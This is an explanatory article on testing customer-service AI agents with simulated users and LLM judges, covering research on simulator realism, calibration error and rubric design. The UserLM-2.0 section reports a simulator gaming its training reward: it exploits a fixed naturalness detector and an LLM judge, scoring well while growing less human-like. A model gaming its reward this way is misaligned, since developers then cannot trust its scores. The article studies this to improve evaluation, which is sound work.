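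GPT-5.5's accuracy on school maths fell from 99.0% to 80.5% with two added facts, two corrections and two changes of task. Its accuracy on a set of real programming problems fell from 86% to 80%. Some models dropped to zero on the programming problems, but at least one of them, GPT-5.1, had used up its allowance of tool calls, so its result depends heavily on the limit the researchers set.

The user in these conversations follows a schedule of changes that a program drew up in advance. By default, the program turns each change into a message using stock phrases, ignoring the agent's last reply. This prevents the user from revealing a fact early, but it also means the user can't answer a question out of turn. Laban and colleagues' design lies in between, since a rule limits each turn to one fact but a model chooses which fact to give.

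### Staying on task and sounding like a person

The simulated users in τ-bench and in Laban and colleagues' experiment are ordinary assistant models instructed to play a customer. This is the most common approach. It needs no training, and a capable model follows even a complicated scenario fairly well. But companies train these models to write complete, well-organised text, and they tend to write that way when they play customers too.

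In *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) compared prompted assistants with people who had used a real chatbot. The researchers divided each person's goal into sub-goals and recorded when the user first mentioned each one. Real people had covered 56% of the goal by the end of their first message, while two prompted assistants, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, had covered 70 to 77%. People also used far fewer words, a median of 34 per sub-goal compared with 83 for GPT-5.6-Sol. A developer who prompts such a model to play the shoe shop's vague second customer may get a customer more like the first.

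A second approach is to fine-tune a model, which means training it further, on the user's side of real conversations. Chatbots are normally trained to predict the assistant's next message, but Naous and colleagues trained UserLM-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, to predict the user's messages instead. They used conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real people's chats with ChatGPT. UserLM-8B sounds much more like a person but often loses track of its goal. In Gul and colleagues' tests, 31% of its messages contributed nothing to the goal, compared with 7% of real people's, and it often stopped too early or not at all. This happens because the training rewards a plausible next message, regardless of whether the user has asked for everything by the end.

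The aims of conveying every fact and imitating people conflict. The surest way to convey every fact is to put them all in the first message, which few people do. People give facts in pieces, go off on tangents and sometimes leave early, and a simulated user that does the same may omit something the test depends on. If the simulated customer never mentions that the shoes arrived twelve days ago, the agent can't check whether they are still within the return period, and its failure doesn't show how it would treat a real customer.

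### UserLM-2.0

In October 2026, Gul and colleagues released UserLM-2.0, which they trained for both aims at once. They started from Llama 3.1 8B and fine-tuned it on WildChat much as Naous and colleagues had done. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task repeatedly and training makes the behaviour in its higher-scoring attempts more likely. For each goal, the simulator held eight conversations with an assistant model, Qwen3.5-9B. Each conversation earned

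reward = quality × (coverage + naturalness + termination)

The quality score is 0 if the simulator copies its instructions word for word, repeats one of its earlier messages, or starts writing the assistant's side, and 1 otherwise. If the quality score is 0, the whole reward is 0.

Coverage is the share of sub-goals that appear in the user's messages, according to an LLM judge. The judge has the list of sub-goals, but the simulator receives only a vague summary of the goal. Rephrasing the instructions therefore adds little coverage, and the simulator has to work out what a person with that goal would ask.

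Naturalness is 1 if a separate detector model puts the chance that a real person wrote the user's messages above 50%, and 0 otherwise. Termination is +0.2 if the simulator ends the conversation after covering every sub-goal, −0.2 if it stops too early, and 0 if it never stops.

Suppose a customer has four sub-goals. A simulator that puts all four into one long message and then stops might score 1 + 0 + 0.2 = 1.2, because the detector identifies it as a simulator. One that covers three in short, convincing messages and leaves early scores 0.75 + 1 − 0.2 = 1.55. Covering all four convincingly and then stopping scores the maximum of 2.2. The formula gives a lot of weight to sounding human, and the result depends on how good the detector is.

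The detector is a small model with 395 million parameters. It reads the goal and the user's messages but not the assistant's replies, because their style would reveal which conversations were simulated. In early experiments, the researchers trained the detector once and then left it unchanged. Within 75 training steps, the simulator was earning nearly the full naturalness reward by writing much longer messages in fewer turns. This narrow pattern worked against that detector, but others easily recognized it. Only 11.3% of the finished simulator's conversations passed the researchers' final test of naturalness.

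Replacing the detector with an LLM judge helped little. When the judge rated naturalness from 1 to 5, 14.0% of the resulting simulator's conversations passed the final test. When it had to pick the real conversation out of a pair, 24.5% passed. Both figures are lower than the 42.0% that the researchers got with no naturalness reward at all, so the simulator had learned to score well with the judge in ways that made it less like a person. Gul and colleagues point out that naturalness depends on many small things, such as message length and the pace of the conversation, which are hard to write down as instructions. Even with the best prompt the researchers found, the pair-picking judge chose the real conversation only 71% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%.

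To solve this, they retrained the detector every 25 steps on equal numbers of real and simulated conversations. Half of the training data came from the latest 25 steps and half from earlier ones, which presumably keeps patterns that fooled earlier detectors from working again. Whenever the simulator developed a new pattern, the next detector could learn to recognise it.

The researchers tested the finished simulator on 2,000 goals, with four conversations for each. They counted a conversation as valid if it passed the quality check, the simulator ended it, it covered at least 80% of the sub-goals, and at least one of three detectors rated it as probably human. One detector was trained specifically against the simulator under test, another was trained against all the simulators, and the third was Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text.

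| Simulated user | Method | Average coverage | Passed as natural | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | Prompting | 79.7% | 10.2% | 6.7% |
| UserLM-8B | Fine-tuning | 64.2% | 50.2% | 13.0% |
| SFTUser-14B | Fine-tuning | 60.7% | 40.9% | 14.1% |
| UserLM-2.0 before reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning | 76.0% | 68.2% | 27.8% |
| UserLM-2.0 | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 88.0% | 71.8% | 46.2% |
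| Real conversations | None | 96.0% | 100.0% | 80.2% |

UserLM-2.0 produced valid conversations more than three times as often as SFTUser-14B, the best earlier simulator, and about seven times as often as GPT-5.6-Sol. GPT-5.6-Sol also lost points for failing to end about half of its conversations. A developer could fix that with a limit on turns, but the comparison wouldn't change much, because only 10.2% of GPT-5.6-Sol's conversations sounded natural.

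The 80.2% for real conversations may be higher than a person would score on the same task. The researchers extracted the goals from those conversations, so the people in them had mentioned nearly everything. Someone given a written goal to act out might forget part of it too.

Reinforcement learning mainly helped the simulator stay on task. The share of conversations that passed as natural rose only from 68.2% to 71.8%, even though passing one of the three detectors was enough. The strictest detector, which was trained against this specific simulator, gave UserLM-2.0's conversations an average 9.4% chance of being real, down from 25.3% before reinforcement learning. The simulator had apparently developed some recognisable patterns despite the retraining.

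Complicated goals also remain difficult for UserLM-2.0. With one sub-goal, 91% of its conversations were valid, but with seven, only 13% were. Since the model is small, a developer can generate many conversations and throw away the invalid ones. Gul and colleagues estimate that 100 valid conversations cost 11 cents with UserLM-2.0 and about $205 with GPT-5.6-Sol.

These numbers may not apply to a shop's support agent. Both the training and the tests used plain chatbot conversations, without an order database, a website or any tools. The sub-goals are also deliberately general, so a simulator can cover "ask for a refund" without getting any detail right. The tests don't measure whether UserLM-2.0 could play the shoe shop's third customer, who has to give one particular wrong order number and later correct it.

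### Widening the range of customers

A simulator can sound human but still sound like the same person in every conversation. The simplest remedy is a persona, a short description that the developer adds to the scenario, like Mei's debts and sadness. Ni and colleagues distinguish four levels of detail. A general simulator plays an average user with no description. A persona adds traits such as age, interests or style, a role-play imitates a particular character, and the most detailed kind works from one real person's history. Personas are easy to write, so a developer can pair every scenario with ten of them. The range of simulated users then depends on which customers the developer thinks of and on how the model portrays, for example, an elderly customer. Ni and colleagues note that such prompts have raised concerns about bias.

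Taking profiles from real conversations avoids some of the guesswork. RealUserSim, for example, has a model read a person's past chats and write a manual for playing that person. The simulator can then play only the people in its collection, or mixtures of them.

In *CUEing User Simulators*, which also appeared in October 2026, Kantharuban and Mueller try to get around this limit with calibrated user embeddings (CUE). An embedding is a list of numbers that represents something, in this case how a person behaves and writes in one conversation.

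To build it, the researchers had four language models write their own replies at various points in real conversations. Another model compared these replies with what the person had written, and with other people's conversations, and turned the differences into short commands. A command might be to leave out thanks, or to give an order number only when the agent asks for it. The researchers then trained one model to convert a conversation into an embedding and another to convert the embedding back into commands. The training discouraged storing the conversation's topic in the embedding, so that they could reuse the same customer in a different task.

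A third model generates new embeddings that resemble the real ones, so the method can simulate customers who match no one in the collection. The commands go into an ordinary prompt, along with eight examples from similar real conversations, so the method works with any assistant model without retraining it.

CUE did widen the range. Kantharuban and Mueller used it on a later version of τ-bench and scored, from 0 to 1, how well the simulated customers' behaviour overlapped with that of real people who had attempted the same tasks. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite scored 0.36 without a persona and 0.83 with CUE. On a collection of casual conversations with people of varied backgrounds, every method they reported scored at least 0.86 for behaviour, so they also compared writing style. By that measure, 81% of the CUE conversations closely resembled a real one, but only 69% of the real conversations had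 a close simulated match. UserLM, the fine-tuned approach, matched 78% of the real conversations, although fewer of its own conversations than CUE's resembled a real one.

More varied and realistic customers didn't always make the test more accurate. Real people succeeded with the agent in 61% of conversations. The table shows how many percentage points each simulator's success rate was from that figure when it played newly generated customers.

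| Model playing the customer | No persona | RealUserSim | CUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 | 35 | 32 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 9 | 5 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 21 | 31 | 12 |

CUE helped a lot with Gemini, made almost no difference with GPT-5.4 Mini and made results worse with Llama. UserLM was off by 39 points, which fits its tendency to wander off task. In a related test with GPT-5.4 Mini, a persona method called PPol produced the customers that an LLM judge found hardest to tell from real people, but its success rate was off by 22 points, compared with 9 for no persona. A persona changes how patient and cooperative the customer is as well as how they write, and either change can make the agent's job easier or harder. Kantharuban and Mueller therefore recommend checking a simulator's success rates directly against those of real users, however human its customers sound.

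## How simulated users differ from real ones

The most direct way to check a simulator is to give real people the same tasks with the same agent. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (March 2026) does this for all 165 shop and airline tasks in τ-bench. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University recruited 451 people to play the customers and had 31 language models play the same customers. The agent ran on GPT-5.2 throughout, so any difference in results had to come from the customer or from chance.

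The participants were paid adults in the United States. Each read a scenario in a side panel, chatted with the agent until the task seemed finished, and then filled in a survey. GPT-5 checked whether each person had followed the scenario and taken the survey seriously, and the researchers kept only the conversations that passed. The final set has 495 conversations, three per task. One of the researchers labelled 51 conversations by hand and judged 40 of them good. GPT-5 had accepted 34 of those 40, and 2 of the other 11. The screening removes people who weren't trying, but it may also remove some of the confusion that real customers bring.

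### Shorter messages and fewer courtesies

As in Gul and colleagues' tests, people wrote less than the models and revealed their facts more slowly. The table compares the people with GPT-4o.

| Share of the customer's turns | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite ("please", "thanks", "sorry") | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Uncertain ("maybe", "I think") | 7.3% | 14.6% |
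| Switching to another request or approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. The human participant gave only his name and postcode, wasn't sure which order it was, and needed eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, wrote full sentences and finished in three. In an airline task where the agent had the wrong booking, the participant just wrote "Wrong reservation", twice. GPT-4o apologised and asked for help finding the right booking, but also told the agent to add three bags to the wrong one.

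A program counted these behaviours by matching words and patterns, so the counts are rough. For example, it counts a complaint about a useless lamp the same as one about a useless agent.

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people. (Kantharuban and Mueller's 61% target comes from 483 conversations in the same study.) It did better with most of the general-purpose models playing the customer, and succeeded 77.8% of the time with the most favourable one. The researchers call this an "easy mode", in which the simulated customers volunteer what the agent needs and put up with its mistakes.

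### One number for similarity

To rank the simulators, the researchers built an index from 0 to 100. For each behaviour, they compared the model's rate M with the human rate H:

similarity = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

Equal rates give a score of 100. GPT-4o's polite turns score 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or 48, and its short turns score only 7. The researchers averaged these scores within four groups of behaviours: style, amount of information, clarification and reactions to errors. The index is the average of those four scores and two others. One measures how closely the simulator reproduces the agent's success rates with people, and the other measures how closely the simulator's survey answers match people's.

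The success-rate part uses the outcome calibration error. It sorts the tasks into groups by difficulty and averages the gaps between the agent's success rates with simulated users and with people:

outcome calibration error = Σ w(g) × |s(g) − h(g)|

Here s(g) is the success rate with simulated users in group g, h(g) is the rate with people, and w(g) is the group's share of the tasks. The Carnegie Mellon team divided the tasks into five groups by the agent's average success across all the simulators. The table gives the error in percentage points.

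| Who played the customer | Similarity index | Outcome calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| People, compared with other people | 92.7 | 8.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 76.0 | 11.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 74.7 | 11.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 73.5 | 17.2 |
| GPT-4o | 71.2 | 9.6 |
| UserLM-8B | 62.0 | 14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.7 | 10.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60.3 | 8.1 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31 models. A newer model isn't necessarily better at simulating a customer, since Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 13 points below the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash.

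The two columns also rank the models differently. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has one of the lowest indexes, yet its calibration error equals the error between separate groups of people. With 165 tasks in five groups, chance alone would produce an error of about 8 points, so the study couldn't have detected a better result. For a developer who only wants to know how often customers will get their refund, calibration error matters more than the index.

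A simulator with serious faults can also score high on the index. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, planted ten faults in a simulator, such as telling it to approve broken work, favour one agent or pursue a different goal. They then checked whether each set of measures gave the faulty version a lower score. The behavioural part of the Carnegie Mellon index didn't reliably drop for any of the ten faults. Three rival sets caught five or six, and the team's own set caught all ten, which is less impressive because the team also designed the faults. The test used sessions in which people built things like web apps and games with an agent, so the index may do better on customer service.

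For one of the missed faults, Zhou and colleagues made the simulator quit conversations early. It normally carried on for longer than real users did, so quitting early moved its average conversation length closer to the human average, and some of their own similarity scores went up.

### Telling the simulator to act human

The Carnegie Mellon team tried to make GPT-5-mini a less polite and less forthcoming simulated user by changing its prompt, using 50 tasks. In the new prompt, they told it to reveal facts gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors.

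| | People | Standard prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite turns | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Share of words in the first two turns | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Uncertain turns | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Emotional turns | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Turns containing a dash | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |
| Similarity index | | 70.9 | 64.6 |
| Outcome calibration error | | 18 | 29 |

Politeness and pacing improved, but the model expressed too much uncertainty and showed less emotion than before, even though it was instructed to be frustrated. Its success rates also moved further from those of people. The researchers describe this as a small first experiment, and a better prompt may well exist.

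### Grading the same conversations

The Carnegie Mellon study also compared people and models as graders by having GPT-5.1 answer the participants' survey questions about the same conversations. GPT-5.1 rated the experience too generously. It averaged 1.11 points higher than the participants on whether the agent seemed human, a question with three options spaced one point apart, and 0.83 points higher on a five-option question about using the agent again. It was slightly stricter, by 0.15 points, on whether the task was done.

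The participants also disagreed with τ-bench's end-state check. They rated 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check as successful. They rated 33% of those that passed as unsuccessful or only partly successful, so at most 67% were full successes. Participants were therefore about as likely to report success after a failed check as after a passed one.

The Carnegie Mellon researchers fairly conclude that the check misses much of what customers care about, but the 70.6% isn't the check's error rate. A customer whose refund went to the wrong card may leave the chat satisfied, and the database check exists to find such mistakes. Some τ-bench tasks also have faulty expected outcomes. Conversely, the check can rightly pass a conversation that disappointed the customer. It passed 81% of the conversations in which participants reported that the shop's policy had blocked their request and the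 agent had explained this clearly.

### Difficulty, dialect and chance

In January, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had already questioned the use of simulated customers in *Lost in Simulation*. They first changed only the simulator, keeping GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 shop tasks. The success rate was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did, with GPT-4o and Kimi K2 Thinking in between. This nine-point difference is bigger than many of the improvements developers hope to detect. The newer simulators may have seen τ-bench in training, which could explain part of the difference.

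The effect is smaller in some tests. In *AppWorld-UL* (2026), where the agent can ask a simulated user for help, results varied with a standard deviation of only 2.2 points when the model behind that user was changed. A manual review found 4 wrong replies out of 312. A simulator probably makes fewer mistakes when it answers an agent's questions from a list of known facts than when it plays the full role of a customer.

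Seshadri and colleagues then recruited about 340 people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each attempted four of 18 shop tasks with the GPT-4o agent. The researchers had chosen the tasks by running the benchmark five times with GPT-4o also playing the customer, then picking three tasks the agent never solved, three it solved once, and so on, up to three it solved all five times.

The American participants succeeded 45.2% of the time and the simulated customer 50.0%. Although these averages are close, the outcome calibration error was 15.1 points. People succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks the agent had never solved with the simulated customer, but only 39.0% of the time on tasks it had solved in three runs out of five. The researchers conclude that simulation makes hard tasks look harder than they are and moderate ones look easier.

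Part of that gap would appear even with a perfect simulator, because the same five runs both sorted the tasks and supplied the simulated success rates. If an agent solves a task one time in five, whoever the customer is, there is a 33% chance (0.8⁵) that it fails all five runs and the task lands in the 0% group. The agent would still solve that task 20% of the time with real people, and the formula would count those 20 points as the simulator's error. This is regression to the mean, in which an extreme result from a few tries usually overstates how extreme the true rate is.

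GPT-4o's original τ-bench results allow a rough estimate of this effect because they indicate how widely the tasks differ in difficulty. The model passed 61% of shop tasks on one attempt, but only about a quarter on all eight of eight attempts. If the true success rates follow a beta distribution, a standard curve for proportions, with a matching average and spread, tasks that failed all five runs would have a true success rate of about 13% on average. Tasks that passed three times would average 60%, and tasks that passed every time 91%. A simulator identical to people would then show a calibration error of about 7 points, or about 10 after including the chance variation from having only three tasks per group.

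Regression to the mean could explain a little under half of the 31-point gap on the hardest tasks, but not the 21-point gap on the tasks of middle difficulty, where the expected rate hardly changes. That second gap is about twice the typical variation from drawing three tasks, so it may be real, but it's weak evidence for a general pattern.

When the researchers told the simulator to be less polite and ran it five more times, 11 of the 18 tasks changed difficulty group. Under the assumptions above, about 11 would also have changed group if the researchers had rerun the original prompt. This casts doubt on their interpretation of the changes as a sign that difficulty depends on the simulator's prompt.

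The differences between groups of people are more convincing, because everyone's tasks came from the same set of 18. White participants who described their everyday English as Standard American succeeded 50.6% of the time, almost the same rate as the simulated users. Black participants who mostly used African American Vernacular English succeeded 39.4% of the time. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was widest among people aged 55 and over, where the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though only 22 of the Black participants in this comparison were that old.

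The calibration errors were 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Since even a perfect simulator would have an error of about 10 points on this test, GPT-4o was a reasonable substitute for the first group but a poor one for the second. A team that tested only with this simulator would unknowingly overestimate its agent's success with the second group by about 11 points.

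The study doesn't show why the agent did worse. Race and dialect always went together in the sample, and dialect was self-reported, so something other than wording could be responsible. One clue is that the agent more often took the right action with the wrong details, such as the wrong item, in conversations with African American Vernacular speakers (39.0%, compared with 25.2%).

Among participants aged 18 to 34, success rates in India, Kenya and Nigeria were between 43.5% and 46.2%, and the differences between countries weren't statistically significant. When the researchers gave the simulated customer a local name and city, the calibration error fell by 7.9 points for India, rose by 8.6 for Kenya and barely changed for Nigeria. With only three tasks per group, changes of that size could easily be due to chance.

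### How shoppers react to a bad agent

Developers often use simulators to test an agent that doesn't work well yet, so a simulated customer should react to bad service as a person would. *ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Google with two shopping assistants for clothes. One was helpful, while the other misread keywords, dwelt on trivia and used a deliberately weakened search. A program sent about one task in five to the bad assistant without telling the shopper.

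The 897 paid participants produced 4,146 conversations. After each one, they reread it and rated how they had felt at every turn. Average frustration was 0.06 with the good assistant and 0.16 with the bad one, and satisfaction fell from 0.38 to 0.23.

The researchers built three simulated shoppers from Google's Gemini models. The first had only a prompt, which allowed it to quit if it got too annoyed. The second was also given three similar human conversations before each message. The third was fine-tuned on the human conversations. In the main test, the human data for the second and third shoppers came only from conversations with the good assistant, and the shoppers were then tested with the bad one. Both showed more frustration and accepted fewer recommendations, as people had. In Google's April account of the project, Meshi and Goldman (2026) write that the prompted shopper largely failed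 to adapt and stayed unnaturally polite and patient.

This suggests that a modest amount of human data teaches a simulator something general about reacting to poor service. However, the evidence is weaker because an LLM judge estimated the simulated shoppers' frustration from the transcripts. The judge's estimates had a correlation of only about 0.17 with the participants' own ratings, and people who read the transcripts did no better. The judge also exaggerated the difference between the two assistants. Its estimates can show whether a simulator's expressed frustration rose or fell, but not by how much.

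Meshi and colleagues trained a detector that separated real from simulated conversations with 99% accuracy. It gave the simulated ones an average 0.4% chance of being real, and all three simulators scored close to zero. Even a simple classifier that used only single words and word pairs was 92% accurate. But these scores don't help much in choosing which simulator would make the best test, because vocabulary can reveal that a user is simulated without making the agent's job any easier or harder.

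### Ordinary chatbot users

*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) introduces realsim, a framework that covers everyday chatbot use. The researchers collected about 1,000 real conversations in 16 areas, from job applications to nutrition, in which someone spent at least four turns on one task. A model summarised each task in a sentence, and seven simulators then attempted it with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant. The researchers compared the real and simulated conversations on eight features: length, intent, feedback, emotion, language level, personal details, knowledge and writing errors.

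Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while GPT-4o-mini wrote 418 and GPT-5.2 wrote 659 when simulating users. The prompted simulators also praised the assistant more and revealed more about their supposed lives. UserLM-8B was closest to real users on most measures, although it wrote only 90 words. It had an advantage because it was trained on one of the two collections that the real conversations came from.

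Adding a persona made simulated users less realistic in some ways. When the researchers replaced "a human user" with a character suited to the task, such as an adult newly diagnosed with diabetes, GPT-5.2's average rose to 2,102 words. They also measured how far the kinds of personal detail differed from those in real conversations, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 100 (no overlap). The persona raised GPT-5.2's distance from 58 to 92, and the distance also rose for the other two prompted models. The simulators were apparently recounting the life stories they had been given.

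Liu and colleagues warn that such simulated users could make chatbots look better than they are. That seems likely, but realsim compares only how users behave, not whether the assistant succeeded, so it can't show how large the effect is.

### Why the error can go either way

Simulators also make agents look worse than they are, so subtracting a fixed amount from every simulated score, such as the 14 points between 77.8% and 63.6%, wouldn't work.

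If an overly cooperative simulator plays the shoe shop's third customer and corrects the order number unprompted, the agent passes without doing the difficult part. If the simulator loses track of its scenario and never gives the correct number, even an excellent agent fails.

In the Carnegie Mellon results, most general-purpose models raised the agent's success rate above the rate with human users, but all four models trained specifically to imitate people or users, including UserLM-8B, lowered it. The researchers attribute this to the models following instructions poorly rather than being realistically difficult users. In Kantharuban and Mueller's study, the personas tested evidently changed who caused the failures. When Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite played real participants, the share of failures caused by the customer differed from the human share by 12 percentage points without a persona, 62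 with RealUserSim and 67 with PPol.

The two errors can also cancel out. In the study by Seshadri and colleagues, the averages for simulated and American users were less than five points apart, even though the gaps within difficulty groups were much larger. Accurate averages are therefore weak evidence that a simulator is realistic, and they may not stay accurate when the developer changes the agent or the tasks.

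People playing customers make mistakes too. In 45 failed conversations of each kind, Seshadri and colleagues blamed the customer alone for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with simulated customers. Some of the human mistakes are realistic, since real customers misunderstand agents and skip questions. Others happen only because the participant is following a script. A participant who read about ill-fitting shoes two minutes ago might forget what is wrong with them, but someone who has just bought them is unlikely to. Part of the "easy mode" gap may therefore come from participants' mistakes in playing their roles, in which case the gap overstates how much simulated customers differ from real ones.

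### What role play leaves out

Role play can also hide differences between simulators and real customers, because a participant who is assigned a goal has agreed to pursue it and is paid to finish the conversation. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) instead used 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a verified payment.

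Chen stopped a sample of these conversations at several points and had a model write the customer's next message. Another model rated the real and simulated messages on a five-point scale from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy). The simulated messages were only 0.09 points too keen for customers who eventually bought, but 0.40 points too keen for those who didn't. Real non-buyers resisted in 25.1% of their messages and weighed up the purchase in 21.9%, compared with 13.5% and 40.1% for simulated non-buyers.

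Telling the simulator that it could be bored or impatient reduced the overall bias to about a fifth, but the difference between buyers and non-buyers hardly shrank. The simulator had become less keen overall, even when it played people who went on to buy. These results come from one service in one country, and a refund request differs from a sales pitch because the customer already wants something. Still, some real customers give up on refunds, and neither τ-bench study can show whether simulated customers give up at the same point.

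Both studies also had people talk to only one agent, GPT-5.2 in the Carnegie Mellon study and GPT-4o in *Lost in Simulation*. The Carnegie Mellon team reran five of the simulators with a Gemini agent and got a similar ranking, but no participants talked to that agent. So neither study shows whether a simulator would pick the better of two agents, which is often what a developer wants to know.

The Carnegie Mellon researchers still defend simulation for fast, repeatable experiments and broad comparisons. A developer can rerun the same 165 simulated customers after every change, which would be slow and expensive with people. After comparing many agents in simulation, the researchers recommend having people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes both easy and hard cases. The developer should report whether the ranking of the agents and the main conclusions stay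 the same with people.

Different simulated users can support the same conclusion about which condition is better, even when they produce different scores. *HAS-Bench* (2026) measured how much an agent built on GPT-4.1 gained from a user's help on 60 tasks. The agent solved 15.0% of the tasks alone and between 26.7% and 40.0% with help, depending on which of four simulated users it worked with. It did better with every simulator, but the estimated gain ranged from about 12 to 25 percentage points.

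## How a judge scores a conversation

The judge's verdict on a simulated conversation depends heavily on what the developer puts in the judge's prompt besides the transcript. The prompt always contains instructions and some criterion of success. The developer can add the scenario, the shop's policy, a log of the agent's tool calls, or a reference answer describing the right outcome. Without the log, the judge can't tell whether the agent issued a refund or only promised one, and without the policy it may accept an incorrect claim such as "you can return them within 90 days".

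*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) used a fairly typical judge for shop and airline agents. The judge received the customer's scenario and a transcript with the messages and tool calls, but not the policy or the expected outcome. It returned pass or fail with an explanation. To limit length, a program cut off every tool result after 600 characters and removed the middle of long transcripts.

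Such cuts can remove information needed for a correct judgment. In some runs, Im also had a model check the agent's database changes before they were made. In one conversation, this checker rejected a legitimate change to an order five times, mostly on the grounds that nothing confirmed the order was still pending. The tool result gave the status at character 950, but the checker received only the first 800 characters.

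The developer also needs a rule for replies that the program can't read as verdicts. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), the program queries the judge once more and counts a second unreadable reply as a failure, so a judge's formatting mistakes can lower an agent's score.

### Four kinds of verdict

A pass-or-fail verdict suits questions with a clear threshold, such as whether the agent refunded the right order, and is the easiest kind to compare with a person's verdict. But a conversation that ends in a refund after three messages and one that takes twelve both pass, and a developer can't tell from "fail" alone what to fix.

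A rating scale can record that one explanation was clearer than another, but two graders who agree about an answer may still disagree about whether it deserves a 3 or a 4. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, gave three inexpensive LLM judges material that people had already graded. On yes-or-no criteria for chemistry answers and health advice, the judges matched the human verdict 70 to 80% of the time. When they rated learners' essays on a scale, they chose the same level as people only 14 to 30% of the time, while individual human raters matched the average of the others 51% of the time. The two results aren't directly comparable, because guessing succeeds more often when there are only two options. But on six of the seven sets that used scales, every LLM judge gave lower ratings on average than people did, perhaps because the human raters followed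 unwritten conventions.

Short scales with careful definitions can work better. In *EVA-Bench*, Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues (2026) tested voice agents for airlines, human resources and IT support. They used three-level scales for three of their measures and refined the judges' prompts on practice examples. Agreement between judges and people was between 0.78 and 0.85 on kappa, a statistic that is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

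In a third format, the judge sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. This works well for choosing between two versions of an agent, because a judge may notice a difference too small to change either answer's rating. But the result doesn't show whether either answer is good enough, since the judge picks a winner even when both are bad. With simulated users, the two conversations also diverge after the agents' first replies, so the judge may be comparing an easy conversation with a hard one.

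A rubric divides the question into separate yes-or-no items. It shows the developer which requirement the agent missed, but it doesn't record a serious mistake that no item covers. The judge can grade all the items together or receive each in a separate request, which costs more but keeps a good grade on one item from influencing the others. Rao and Callison-Burch tried both methods and reached the same overall conclusions with each.

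### A rubric for the return request

The shoe shop's third customer is furious and begins with an order number in which two digits are swapped. A rubric for that scenario could contain six items:

1. Did the agent point out that the order number didn't match the customer before changing any order?
2. Did the agent confirm from the order record that the shoes arrived within the last 30 days?
3. Did the agent get the customer's agreement before issuing the refund?
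4. Was everything the agent said about the refund and the return policy correct?
5. Did the agent explain how much money the customer would get back, and how?
6. Did the agent stay polite and avoid blaming the customer for the wrong number?

For each item, the judge answers "yes", "no" or "cannot assess" and points to the message or tool call that supports the answer. A program separately checks that the database contains exactly one new refund, on the right order.

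The developer must then combine the answers. An agent that refunds a stranger's order without noticing the mismatch might still get five of the six items right, and an average of 83% would hide the mistake. Bogavelli and colleagues avoid this by requiring a conversation to reach a minimum on every measure. To pass on accuracy, for example, the final database must be exactly right, and the agent's statements and spoken details must each meet a separate threshold. The shoe shop could require the first four items and report the last two separately.

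### Criteria that fit the scenario

The same rubric would be wrong for the other two customers. The first gives the correct order number, so the agent has no mismatch to point out. With the second, the agent should ask for the missing facts before doing anything else. If the shoes had arrived 45 days ago, the agent should refuse the refund.

The developer therefore has to write the criteria along with each scenario. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) did this in τ²-bench, the version of τ-bench that added the phone company. Each task can use its own selection of checks on the final database, the facts in the agent's messages, its actions, or the state of the customer's phone. A task can also include a plain-language statement about the conversation, such as "the agent diagnosed the cause of the issue".

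A well-matched rubric can still fail if the simulated customer departs from the scenario. If the third customer gives the correct number at the start, the first item should get "cannot assess" rather than "no". A judge that sees the scenario has the correct number before the agent does, so its instructions should require it to assess each step by the information available to the agent at the time.

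Broad criteria are hard to apply, even for people. Im and a colleague checked 120 conversations against the policy, and their judgments of whether the agent had followed it matched in only 65% of cases. They then narrowed the question to whether the final result complied, and agreement rose to 74%. None of the automatic methods Im tried did better on this question than answering "compliant" every time. Im suggests turning each clause of the policy into a separate check, as the second item above does with the 30-day rule.

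### When the simulated user is at fault

To find out whether the simulated customer caused a failure, a judge has to grade the customer's messages against the customer's instructions. In *J-tau*, GPT-5.6 Sol used τ-bench's review tool to sort the errors in each customer message by type and severity. With one agent, 62.8% of conversations contained a customer error, but only 23.9% contained one that affected the result.

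Human reviewers have found fewer critical errors. Barres and colleagues had two reviewers read each of 200 conversations from τ²-bench. The simulated customer made an error that prevented success in 13% of the airline conversations, 12% of the shop conversations and 6% of the phone company ones. In *τ-Knowledge* (2026), a later benchmark in the same series, reviewers found such errors in only 4 of 194 conversations. The rate evidently depends on the simulator and the tasks, so a developer has to measure it for each test.

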